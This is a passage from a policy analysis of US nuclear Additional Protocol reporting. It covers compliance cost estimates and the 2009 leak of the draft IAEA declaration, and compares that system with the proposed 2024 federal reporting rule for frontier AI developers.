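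Once the host team lets information leave the factory, its protection depends on the American government and the IAEA. The Act exempts everything the government acquires under the protocol from the Freedom of Information Act, so a competitor cannot obtain it by filing a request. The executive branch told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that IAEA staff who leaked commercial secrets could lose their legal immunity and face civil and criminal penalties. The committee found that the agency had a consistently good record with American information, but still recommended that the President notify Congress within 30 days of finding persuasive evidence that an IAEA employee had wilfully disclosed an American company's secrets and caused a financial loss. The provision does not entitle the company to compensation.

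## The cost of compliance

An IAEA visit takes far more of a company's time than its yearly report, but BIS expected only two visits a year when it issued the Regulations in 2008. It estimated that the whole system would cost companies and universities $139,142 a year, or about $1,079 for each organisation that had to report. Later estimates of the time involved are lower. The paperwork is cheap, but the estimates contain mistakes and leave out costs that a company might notice more than the paperwork.

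### What counts as burden

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency needs approval from OMB, the White House budget office, to ask ten or more people for the same information. The agency must estimate the *burden*, the time and money people spend providing it. OMB's approval comes with a control number, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid one. BIS therefore has to keep its approval current to penalise a company for withholding a report.

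In its 2008 estimate, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted the time an organisation needs to read the instructions, search its records, gather the data, and complete and check the forms. It did not count legal advice or staff training separately. It also counted only organisations that it expected to report, so the total left out the time spent by companies that searched their records and found nothing to report.

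That last omission matters most for universities. Suppose a university's research office asks 200 laboratory heads whether their work is reportable, and each spends 15 minutes on the answer, for a total of 50 hours. BIS estimates that the form itself takes about six hours if one of them has a reportable project, but if none does, the official burden on the university is zero.

### The 2008 estimate, step by step

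BIS began with the number of organisations. A Commerce Department office surveyed industry, and the NRC reviewed its licensees. Together they expected reports from 119 locations and from 10 sites of nuclear facilities that the IAEA had selected for safeguards, or 129 respondents in all. BIS then added up four costs:

| Cost | Calculation | Hours a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 2,161 hours × $37.20 × 1.2 | 2,161 | $96,467 |
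| IAEA visits | 2 visits × $16,035 | 1,153 | $32,070 |
| Compliance reviews | 25 reviews × 1.7 hours × $37.20 × 1.2 | 43 | $1,897 |
| Record storage | 129 respondents × 1.5 square feet × $45 | not counted | $8,708 |
| Total | | 3,357 | $139,142 |

The cost estimate uses an hourly salary of $37.20 plus 20% for overhead. Reports take about 17 hours and cost about $748 per respondent. The storage cost is the rent on the office floor space that a filing cabinet occupies.

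An organisation that filed its report and had no visit or review would pay about $815 for the report and the storage. One that received inspectors would pay about $16,850, some twenty times as much, so hardly any organisation would pay the average of $1,079. BIS estimated that a single visit would take 576 hours of work, or 18 employees working full-time for four days, but did not break the figure down. The estimate seems high for a tube factory that inspectors might leave the same evening, though a large plant with many secrets to protect could need that much.

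BIS nevertheless used the average to certify the rule under the Regulatory Flexibility Act. The Act requires an agency to analyse a rule's effect on small organisations unless it certifies that the rule will not impose a significant cost on a substantial number of them. BIS thought that most of the 129 had more than 500 employees, but it lacked the data to be sure, so it assumed that all of them were small. It then certified the rule because the average cost, $1,079, was a small percentage of a typical small business's net annual revenue. A laboratory with five employees might find $16,850 significant, but with only two visits a year, BIS could still have argued that the number of such laboratories was not substantial.

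### Two oddities in the arithmetic

BIS used 129 respondents throughout its calculations, but wrote elsewhere in the same document that about 156 were subject to the requirements. It did not explain the difference. Most likely, someone added the 25 expected reviews and two expected visits to the 129 reports, which makes exactly 156. If so, the larger figure counts some organisations twice, and 129 is the better estimate.

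The cost of visits is harder to explain. A cost of $16,035 for 576 hours is about $27.80 an hour, while BIS valued time spent on reports at $44.64 an hour including overhead. Even without overhead, the rate for reports is a third higher than the rate for visits. Visits may involve more junior staff, such as technicians and guards, but they also need managers and probably a lawyer. If BIS had used $44.64 for both, each visit would have cost about $25,700 and the yearly total would have been about $158,500. BIS's conclusion would still have held, because the average would have risen only to about $1,230.

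### Why the later estimates are lower

BIS has to renew its approval from OMB about every three years, and it publishes a new estimate each time. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2011) put the burden at 844 hours, a quarter of the 2008 figure, but listed 500 respondents. The Department of Commerce's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2014) repeated both numbers.

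| Year of estimate | Respondents | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 129 | 3,357 |
| 2011 | 500 | 844 |
| 2014 | 500 | 844 |
| 2020 | 500 | 920 |
| December 2023 | 549 | 920 |

The table shows four times as many organisations but only about a quarter of the hours, because the 920-hour estimate covers only the forms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains this in *Supporting Statement 0694-0135*, which it filed with OMB in 2023 to justify the renewal. BIS no longer included visits or compliance reviews, which had made up more than a third of the hours in 2008. The 844 hours probably excluded visits too, because the longest response in that estimate took six hours.

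The fair comparison is therefore between 2,161 hours for reports in 2008 and 920 in 2023. BIS said this was partly because the sites of nuclear facilities had much less to do after their first year, since little had changed since their initial reports. Fewer organisations also reported than BIS had forecast, with 63 locations and 11 sites for 2022, or 74 in all, instead of 129.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the number of respondents as 549 in its public notice of December 2023, four months after giving 500 for the same renewal. Neither figure matches its own count of 74 or the roughly 310 forms in its tables, so the number did not really rise to 549. The Bureau used 100 respondents to calculate the cost of storage. The 26 beyond its count of 74 may have filed only the one-page "no changes" report, which the tables leave out. The 920 hours average less than two per respondent if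 there were 549 respondents, but more than twelve if there were 74.

BIS found that a report averaged about 25 pages, so it cut the floor space it assumed for each one from 1.5 square feet to 0.15. This lowered its estimate of the storage cost to $674 a year in total. The public notice of August 2023 gave a yearly cost of $5,400, which is what the 2008 formula produces for 80 reports, so BIS had probably not updated the figure.

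### How reliable are the 920 hours?

BIS calculated the 920 hours by multiplying the number of forms of each type by the average time needed to complete one, but both the form counts and the average times are unreliable.

The time estimates come from a small survey. In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security told OMB, in *Additional Protocol to the U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Report Forms*, that the Commerce Department had sent draft forms to nine organisations and asked how long they would take. Seven replied. Only two estimated the time for the research forms, at four and eight hours. Three estimated the time for the manufacturing form, at ten minutes, three hours and four hours.

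Based on the averages, the tube maker needs 23 minutes to certify its report, 49 minutes to give its contact details and 143 minutes to describe its manufacturing, just over three and a half hours in all. At the 2008 rate, that costs about $160. A university with a private enrichment project needs a little over seven hours, which costs about $320. These figures are plausible, but they are based on predictions by a few organisations that had not yet had to file a report.

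BIS said its 2022 form counts were the actual numbers submitted, but the count for each form was exactly the same as in 2016 and 2019. Factories open and close, research grants end, and mines shut down, so the counts are very unlikely to have all stayed the same. BIS probably copied the table from one renewal to the next.

The table also greatly overstates the time needed for the forms on which sites of nuclear facilities describe their buildings. Sites submitted 74 of these forms, and BIS allowed 360 minutes for each, but the two answers it listed for the form were 180 and 132 minutes, an average of 156. The 360 minutes is the figure for the research form, which is in the same row of the table for locations, so someone seems to have copied the wrong column. BIS also recorded 3,293 minutes for the sites' eleven contact forms, although its average of 49 minutes per form gives about 535.

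Correcting these mistakes and a smaller one for manufacturing lowers the sites' share from 530 hours to about 237, and the total from 920 to about 627. BIS has therefore probably overstated the time organisations spend on the forms by almost half. Its estimate also omits visits, and one visit of the length it assumed in 2008 would nearly double the corrected total.

Companies that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates can have much more to do under a separate set of requirements. The NRC's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material, Implementation of US/IAEA Agreement* (2026) estimates that these take eleven respondents a total of 4,026 hours a year, an average of 366 hours each. The estimate covers nuclear material accounting, ordinary IAEA inspections and complementary access, and it includes about six organisations in American territories in the Caribbean that come under a different agreement.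 Most of this work would exist without the Additional Protocol, but the estimate gives an idea of how light the protocol's forms are compared with traditional safeguards.

The NRC asked OMB to renew that approval in April 2026. BIS last renewed its own approval at the end of 2023, so its next estimate is due around the end of 2026.

### What companies said about the cost

The Commerce Department asked the public about the likely impact in November 2002, before it had written any rules. Only two organisations replied, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2014 statement. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's trade association, wrote that it "does not foresee significant burdens on industry". It expected uranium companies to add a little to reports they already sent the government. It thought the largest effect would be on research because, as far as it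 knew, the government had never compiled information of that kind.

The institute was right about research. In BIS's latest figures, research forms account for about 240 of the 390 hours that locations spend on reporting, although the time estimated for each form depends on those two survey answers.

The other reply came from USEC, a uranium enrichment company. It could not estimate the cost until it knew what the law and regulations would require. It also could not tell how far the protocol might compromise its confidential business information or Restricted Data. The only organisation that commented on the draft regulations in 2008 was also worried about secrets, and BIS recorded no complaint from it about the hours or expense.

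For companies like these, the possible loss of a secret is a much bigger concern than the cost of the paperwork. A competitor that learned how an enrichment machine worked could cost the machine's owner far more than $139,142. The burden estimate leaves out that risk, even though it was the main concern companies raised.

BIS invited comments on the burden again in 2014 and 2023 and received none either time. This is weak evidence that the burden is low. Companies usually complain about a government form that takes thousands of hours, but they had little to gain by objecting to this one, because BIS has little freedom to drop a question that the protocol requires. A small laboratory that had never heard of the Regulations was also unlikely to read notices about renewing them.

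The largest gap in this record concerns universities. BIS named them among the main groups it expected to affect, and the research forms take the longest to complete, but no university answered the 2002 inquiry. The discussion of cost therefore never covered the work of searching departments for reportable projects, which could take a university longer than filling out the forms.

### What the government spends

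The government spends far more on processing the reports than companies spend on writing them. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated the yearly cost to itself and the NRC at $1,087,203:

- $800,000 for maintaining and supporting the electronic system
- $149,885 for two part-time employees at the Commerce Department
- $137,318 for one full-time employee at the NRC

BIS did not put a dollar value on companies' time in that estimate. At the 2008 rate of $44.64 an hour, 920 hours would be worth about $41,000, and the two agencies would be spending about 26 times as much as the companies. Wages have risen since 2008, but if the rate had doubled, the agencies would still be spending about 13 times as much. They spend about $14,700 for each of the 74 locations and sites.

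Almost three-quarters of the money goes on the electronic system, although companies have continued to file on paper. In 2014 BIS said budget constraints had kept it from building an online service. In 2023 it expected to open one to the public by the end of 2024, but as of August 2026 the Regulations still did not provide for online filing. Such a service might save the average company about an hour a year, far too little to justify $800,000. A better argument for it is that officials would no longer have to copy entries from paper and could find errors sooner.

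Even $1.09 million is less than the whole public cost, because it covers only two agencies and leaves out the Defense and Energy Departments' checks of draft entries and the assessments, made every five years, of what inspectors could learn. Most of this work would be unnecessary in a purely domestic reporting system, because it is done only because the information goes abroad. A government that wanted to share AI companies' reports with other countries should therefore expect the security review to add considerably to its own costs.

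### Careful design or a small industry?

BIS credits the low burden to careful design. The forms require only what the United States must declare, in little detail, and a company with nothing new to report can send a single page. This helps explain why the average location spends only about six hours a year on its forms.

The national total is low mainly because the industry is small. BIS's latest table lists only 13 manufacturing forms and 16 hard-rock mine forms for the whole country. If the same forms applied to 63,000 locations instead of 63, each company would still spend six hours on them, but the total would rise to about 390,000 hours, worth more than $17 million at the 2008 rate.

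Few companies train the largest AI models, so a reporting rule for ten developers would take a small number of hours nationally even if each developer spent a thousand hours on it. The time each company spends is therefore the more useful comparison. In the nuclear system that time is short because the government asks for so little. An AI developer could probably also report the location of a data centre and a rounded figure for training compute in a few hours, but it would need much longer to describe how it had tested a model for dangerous abilities.

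The nuclear forms could take even less time. Of the 40 research forms that locations submitted, 39 were for projects that the federal government already funded, authorised or controlled. By BIS's averages, these 39 forms took 234 hours, or 60% of all the time that locations spent on reporting. BIS says it needs them because the Energy Department and the NRC do not hold all the details that the protocol requires. If the Energy Department collected those details when it awarded a grant, most of this reporting might be unnecessary.

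Similarly, the owner of a working mine has to give much the same facts to more than one agency. The Energy Department surveys uranium production but reports only totals for working and idle mines. Each quarter, a safety agency in the Labor Department collects the name, address and status of every mine except abandoned ones. State governments hold further information that the federal government cannot directly use. Because of these gaps, BIS asks the owners itself.

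A low total could also mean that some organisations are not reporting. The remaining research form was the only one that a location filed for a project without government involvement. There may be only one such project in the country, since private companies have little reason to study enrichment or reprocessing without federal support. But BIS told OMB that the government has no other source of information about this research. If a privately funded laboratory did not know it had to report and never filed a form, the burden estimate would just be a few hours lower.

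## The system in operation since 2009

The United States sent its first declaration to the IAEA on 3 July 2009, two days before the deadline. It treats these declarations as confidential, but a draft of the first one became public by accident. Outsiders therefore know much more about that declaration than about the later ones.

### What the United States has declared

The draft was 266 pages long and listed hundreds of civil nuclear facilities and activities, according to *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report gives no exact count. The Energy Department supplied most of the information, including entries on its national laboratories at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge. The NRC covered the plants it licenses, and the Commerce Department covered other private industry,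 such as conventional uranium mines. Private companies therefore supplied the smaller part of the declaration, although the government had needed the Act mainly to reach them.

The draft also gives a rare view of how officials use the national security exclusion, though it can't show what they left out. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009) pointed out in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* that the exclusion would, in theory, let the United States declare only a few isolated programmes. The draft was far broader, covering civil work at weapons laboratories and even a store of highly enriched uranium at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The United States had already volunteered uranium at Y-12 for safeguards, so the IAEA learned less from that entry than it might seem.

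Later annual declarations contain only changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* counts 298 changes and new activities in that year's declaration, plus 261 exports of nuclear equipment and materials in the quarterly reports. The 298 leaves out any factory that carried on as before, so it is not the total number of declared activities.

The best public breakdown for organisations outside the government comes from the paperwork statement that the Bureau of Industry and Security filed in 2023. It counted 63 locations for 2022, 37 under Commerce's rules and 26 under the NRC's. The table shows how many forms these locations and the 11 sites filed for each activity.

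| Activity | Commerce locations | NRC locations | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research with federal involvement | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Research without federal involvement | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacturing | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Uranium hard-rock mines | 16 | 0 | no such form |
| Plants that concentrate uranium or thorium | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Holdings of impure uranium or thorium | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Buildings on the site | no such form | no such form | 74 |

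These figures are at best a rough guide, because BIS probably copied them from an earlier year. They also leave out the Energy Department's own locations and include no export forms, although the quarterly reports covered hundreds of exports.

BIS compiles the entries in a central database that runs on software from the IAEA. In December 2024, a rule on the Additional Protocol Regulations, probably the one on online filing, was at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). The Regulations had still not changed by August 2026.

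### How often the IAEA visits

In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected two IAEA visits a year. Its report for fiscal 2023 gives no figure for visits under the Additional Protocol, though it counts 14 international inspections at American chemical plants. There may have been no IAEA visits that year, or BIS may have left them out of the report. Congress should know more, because the President has to pass on to it what the IAEA tells the United States about its visits.

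A low number would not mean the system had failed, because these visits are not routine and the IAEA has little to discover in the United States.

The preparations of the government's own laboratories are better documented. *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force* (Joe and Hoiland, 2009) describes training, tabletop exercises, draft declarations and a mock IAEA visit. In July 2015 the coordinators from the Energy Department's laboratories met at Oak Ridge to compare their experience, according to *Report on July 2015 Additional Protocol Coordinators Best Practices Workshop* (Gitau, Burbank and Finch, 2016). One topic was how to report research that several laboratories share. This is difficult because two laboratories could both report the same project, or each could assume that the other had.

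A private company is unlikely to have rehearsed like this. The tube maker may have one employee who fills in the form every January and has never met an inspector.

### What a lack of penalties would show

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports 65 criminal convictions for export violations and about $108 million in civil penalties. Its main text does not mention the Additional Protocol. This omission is only weak evidence that BIS brought no cases under the Act, because export-control law sets the report's topics and the protocol is not one of them.

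If 74 locations and sites had reported every year since the system began, they would have filed about 1,300 reports by now. If one report in a hundred had involved a wilful violation and BIS had caught them all, there would have been about 13 cases. Assuming BIS would catch such violations, a record of no penalties under the Act would suggest that the organisations it knows about rarely break the rules on purpose.

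But BIS is unlikely to catch every violation, and it cannot fine a company for a careless one. It may also prefer to get a missing report by letter or telephone, which would leave no public case. Above all, a clean record would not be evidence about organisations that have never reported.

### How BIS can find companies that do not report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies partly on telling people about the rules. Its 2023 paperwork statement mentioned seminars and publications about the "impending implementation" of the protocol, which had been in force for fourteen years. BIS had evidently copied the passage from an older document, so the statement is poor evidence of how much outreach it does now.

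To write to an organisation directly, BIS first needs a name. How easily it can find one depends on the activity:

- Mines are fairly easy to trace through the Labor Department's records, unless they are abandoned or decommissioned.
- Most federal money for fuel-cycle research comes from the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear Energy, so its grant records could lead BIS to the recipients.
- Manufacturers that export may already be in BIS's own files. In fiscal 2023 it approved 1,710 applications to export or re-export items under nuclear non-proliferation controls. Many of these items would not be on the protocol's list, but the applications at least show who sells sensitive equipment abroad.
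- A manufacturer that sells only in the United States is harder to find. For the tube maker, the best lead might be a customer, since the NRC licenses the plants that put fuel into zirconium tubes.

For privately funded research, BIS has no such records and would have to depend on publications, patents, tips or the laboratory's own honesty.

### What stays confidential, and what stays in Washington

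U.S. Congress' *Public Law 109-401* (2006) exempts the information companies report from freedom-of-information requests, so officials can refuse to release it. The exemption does not itself forbid officials to publish the information, but other federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets without authority.

Some of what a company reports never leaves the United States. The protocol does not require the company's signed certification or its staff's telephone numbers. A mine's owner reports how much the mine produced, but the declaration gives only a national total unless the IAEA asks about a particular mine. This protects the owner less if very few mines are working, because the total nearly reveals each one's output. The tube maker doesn't get this protection, because the declaration includes each factory's production. Research laboratories do not have to report their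 results.

The protocol requires the IAEA to maintain strict rules against disclosing commercial and industrial secrets. The agency's Board of Governors, on which the United States sits, reviews the rules periodically. The IAEA gives these declarations its highest level of protection, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", and shows them only to staff who need to see them. IAEA officials told GAO that a leak could expose business secrets, create security problems or reveal discrepancies between countries' reports.

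These rules bind the IAEA, but the country that wrote the declaration may publish it. The United States accidentally published its own in 2009.

### How the draft declaration became public

The Energy Department, Commerce and the NRC each marked their contributions to the draft "Official Use Only", a label for sensitive but unclassified information, and the NRC delivered its data to Commerce by hand on a disc. But when Commerce combined the contributions, the IAEA's software put the IAEA's own marking on the pages, which has no legal force in the United States, and did not allow an American one. Commerce officials told GAO that they could have added an American label only by printing, stamping and scanning every page. Nobody did this, because the agencies assumed that the draft would never become public.

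The State Department then prepared a covering letter and a message from the President to Congress, using a different label, "Sensitive but Unclassified". The National Security Council reviewed the package for the White House and gave it to the White House clerks without telling them to treat it differently from the documents they normally handle, which Congress may print.

The clerks delivered the draft to the House of Representatives on 5 May 2009, 59 days before it went to Vienna, so the government seems to have fallen a day short of the Act's 60-day notice period. GAO's timeline gives the date as 3 May, but that was a Sunday, and its fuller account describes a delivery on 5 May while the House was in session.

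The House Parliamentarian read the President's one-page message but not the 266 pages that came with it. He took "unclassified" to mean that the House could publish the document and ordered it printed. The clerk who had to send it to the printer was less sure. She locked it in a safe and asked four offices for advice:

- A colleague in the House told her that she could print it because it was unclassified.
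- The director of the House security office told her to ask the IAEA and the White House.
- An IAEA official in New York told her, correctly, that each country decides whether to publish its own declaration.
- The White House clerk's office told her that the document was unclassified. She understood this as permission to print, but the White House's lawyers said the office had given no advice about printing.

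On 6 May she sent the draft to the Government Printing Office (GPO), which had until seven the next morning to print it. GPO staff proofread the President's message twice, but only for spelling and format, and scanned the rest without reading it. According to the GPO Inspector General, the title plainly described the document as a list of sites and activities declared to the IAEA. The GPO put the document online on 7 May.

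The draft stayed there for almost four weeks. On 1 June the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that follows government secrecy, found it and posted a copy. The press reported this the next day, and the Printing Office took the draft down, but copies were still on several other websites in October. The office had also printed more than 900 paper copies and sent out about 240. By December it had around 670 locked in a safe.

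### What the draft revealed, and what GAO recommended

The draft contained fourteen diagrams of buildings or facilities. One showed part of the building at Y-12 where the government stores highly enriched uranium, and the text gave the vault number. Another showed a plutonium store at Savannah River in South Carolina. Eleven showed commercial nuclear sites, including the building that holds spent fuel at the Turkey Point reactor in Florida.

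Opinions differed about the danger. Senator Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, called the draft "a virtual treasure map", according to The Washington Times (2009). eWeek's *U.S. Nuclear Information Leaked on GPO Web site* reported that Energy Secretary Steven Chu told a House hearing he was concerned about the Y-12 store. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told The Washington Times (2009) that the mistake was "probably more embarrassing than dangerous".

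The agencies later told GAO that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. They made no formal assessment because they had already checked the draft several times for secrets, so their conclusion rested partly on their own earlier work. The Energy Department also asked its laboratories to review their defences, and did not strengthen any of them. The NRC contacted the licensees in the draft. Only the operators of Turkey Point were worried, and they decided that their existing precautions were enough.

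Aftergood (2009), who ran the Federation's work on secrecy, found it odd that GAO still accepted the label "sensitive" for a document whose publication had done no harm. Officials argued that compiling the facts made them sensitive, even though most were already public. A single list would save an attacker some research, but if it had increased the danger much, the agencies would probably have strengthened security somewhere.

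Companies had a better reason to complain, because the draft gave some plants' actual annual production, while the public normally sees only the amount a plant is licensed to produce. GAO had agreed to examine the effect on national security, so it did not investigate whether any competitor had benefited. In the system's first year, the American government itself disclosed commercial information it had promised to protect.

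GAO did not blame any single office. It criticised the lack of common rules, training and clear instructions, and praised the clerk who had tried to find out what to do. Federal agencies were using more than 107 different markings for sensitive unclassified information at the time, so her confusion was understandable. GAO made four recommendations:

- Commerce, the Energy and State Departments and the NRC should agree on how to mark and handle future declarations.
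- The State Department should put in the President's message whether Congress may print the documents.
- The White House should consider revising its procedures and train its staff before the next declaration, due in May 2010.
- The Printing Office should adopt its inspector general's proposals, which included written procedures and training for handling sensitive documents.

The Energy and State Departments and the Printing Office agreed with the recommendations. The NRC at first neither agreed nor disagreed, but told the Senate in February 2010 that it supported them (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2010).

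Energy and State officials also worried that other countries could use the draft to check whether the American declaration was complete and accurate, and might then press the IAEA to inspect the United States more thoroughly. Inspectors would then have less time for countries such as Iran and Syria. This concern about priorities is sensible, but it fits poorly with the declaration's purpose, because officials saw a risk in letting foreign governments examine an example that is supposed to encourage them.

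### Whether the example persuaded other countries

American officials presented the protocol as a way to encourage other countries. *Department of Energy Efforts to Promote Universal Adherence* (2009) described its entry into force as part of a campaign to have every country adopt one, and PBS News Hour (2009) mentioned Iran as a country the declaration might influence. Uribe and colleagues were more cautious, writing six months after the protocol took effect that nobody yet knew what influence the American precedent would have.

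The number of countries with a protocol has grown. By July 2009, 86 non-nuclear-weapon states had adopted the full model, according to Uribe and colleagues. Adding the five nuclear-weapon states makes 91. The total had reached 129 by May 2017, according to *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol* (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol* gives 133 for 2018, out of 181 countries with safeguards agreements. Another 15 had signed protocols but not yet brought them into force.

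The United States did not necessarily cause this growth. An average of between seven and eight countries a year joined in the twelve years before July 2009, and about five a year in the eight years after. The slowdown doesn't prove that the American example failed, since the most willing countries probably joined first. But nearly all of the 86 must have decided to join before the American protocol took effect, so the United States could have influenced them only by signing in 1998 or by promising to ratify.

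American help is another possible reason other countries adopted protocols. Congress asked the President for a report on how the United States could persuade other countries to adopt protocols and help the IAEA put them into effect. A country that adopted one after American experts trained its officials might have done so because of the training rather than because of what the United States declared about its own factories.

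The other four nuclear-weapon states are a useful comparison because their position was the most similar to that of the United States. All four signed after the United States had accepted the whole model text, but they accepted less of it. The Russian and Chinese protocols do not provide for complementary access.

The countries that stayed out often had other reasons. Those without a protocol in force in 2018 included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and American declarations about tube factories do not meet that condition. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it until 2006, then applied it again from 2016 to 2021 under an agreement that relaxed sanctions. The American protocol had been in force since 2009, so it can't explain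 why Iran resumed in 2016 or stopped in 2021.

The most convincing evidence would be a government's statement that it joined because the United States had, like the statements West Germany and Japan made about the original offer in the 1960s.

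## Reporting duties placed on AI companies so far

In September 2024 BIS, the bureau that collects the nuclear reports, proposed that companies building the largest AI models report to it every quarter. The rule never took effect, but it is the closest the United States has come to a nuclear-style reporting system for AI. Reporting duties in California and the European Union have since taken effect, New York's begin on 1 January 2027, and members of Congress have put forward three federal proposals.

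### Training compute, clusters and frontier developers

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, or *weights*. The total number of calculations is called training compute, and American rules mostly use a threshold of 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros). The threshold is convenient because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less compute.

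A computing cluster is a large group of machines linked by a fast network so that they can train one model together. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the threshold. The term excludes a bank that only uses such a model or a start-up that builds an app on it. Most of the laws place their heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which they define by revenue or spending.

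### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 survey

The American duty began with *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, *dual-use foundation models*, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

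On 26 January 2024, without waiting for a regulation, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Major AI developers and providers of computing power had sent in their first answers by the time BIS proposed a permanent rule, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

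### What BIS proposed in September 2024

The proposed rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have replaced the single survey with a continuing duty. Either of two activities would have triggered it:

- a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training

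A cluster of that speed needs roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At its theoretical maximum, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient, so a month is a more realistic estimate. A company with a smaller cluster could still pass 10²⁶ operations by training for longer, and the first trigger would then apply. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

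BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, in line with industry practice. Without that rule, two developers doing identical work could have reported totals that differed by a factor of two.

The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations (including their foreign branches), and to anyone located in the United States. An American company would therefore have had to report a cluster its foreign branch ran abroad, while the nuclear Regulations cover only locations in the United States.

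Companies would have emailed BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing any reportable activity planned for the following six months, whereas the nuclear reports describe the previous year. A developer planning to start a large training run in July would have had to notify BIS by 15 April. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them and seven more to answer any follow-up, so BIS could easily have had its answers before training began. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a run in May might not have told BIS until July, but few companies can arrange that much computing power so quickly.

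The questions had to cover four subjects:

- training activities under way or planned, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company had done about them
- other information on safety, reliability or risks to national security

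BIS was interested in tests of whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself, but the list of subjects was open-ended. An AI developer would have learned the exact questions only after notifying BIS, whereas a nuclear manufacturer can read them in advance on Form AP-5.

A company that had reported once but had nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before the duty lapsed. BIS would have noticed if a known developer stopped reporting.

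BIS estimated that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would have spent about 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter. That is more than fifty times what an average nuclear location spends on its forms. BIS did not explain how it reached 5,000 hours.

### The Defense Production Act and the objections to using it

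Congress had not passed a law requiring AI companies to report, so BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act allows the President to require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can do. BIS already used this power to survey defence suppliers, and it presented the AI rule as an addition to those surveys.

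The Federal Register notice therefore explains why each question matters for defence. The government needed to know which companies were building advanced models because weapons makers would want to use them. It needed safety results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in military equipment, and security details because an enemy might sabotage or steal a model. It also had to prepare for enemies who used these models to develop weapons.

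Critics thought this stretched the Act too far. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that wider worries, including algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, had driven the order. Yet the order based its testing and reporting requirements on a Cold War law about national defence. This complaint is reasonable against the order as a whole but less persuasive against the survey, because the Act gives broad power to collect information and the military plainly has an interest in models that can find software flaws. The President revoked the order before any court had decided the question.

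NetChoice, a trade group whose members included Google, Meta and Amazon, objected in 2023 that the order's broad rules would keep new companies out of the market. The BIS proposal posed little threat to newcomers, because only well-resourced technology companies could afford to reach its thresholds. Those companies' practical concerns were probably more about paperwork and secrecy. BIS invited comments on how often companies should report, how it should store their answers and whether the thresholds were right.

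BIS called the information "extremely sensitive". The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish it unless the President determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The Act also makes it a crime to wilfully fail to provide required information, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

### Why the duty fell so easily

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Donald Trump did so with Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. BIS never finalized the rule, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists only as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development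 of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

A President acting alone can revoke an earlier President's order, whereas repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress and usually the President's consent. The nuclear reporting system also uses an executive order, but the 2006 Act requires the President to issue one. A President who revoked it would have to replace it, and the penalties for withholding a required report would remain in the Act.

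The AI rule was also weak because BIS never finalized it. If BIS had issued a final rule, the new administration would normally have had to propose its repeal, take comments and give reasons. Without one, officials could simply take no action.

Revoking the order removed the instruction to survey AI companies but left the legal authority behind the rule in place. A 2012 executive order had delegated the President's authority under the Defense Production Act to the Commerce Department, and BIS's proposal cited that order too. The administration could probably have used that authority to send AI companies another mandatory survey.

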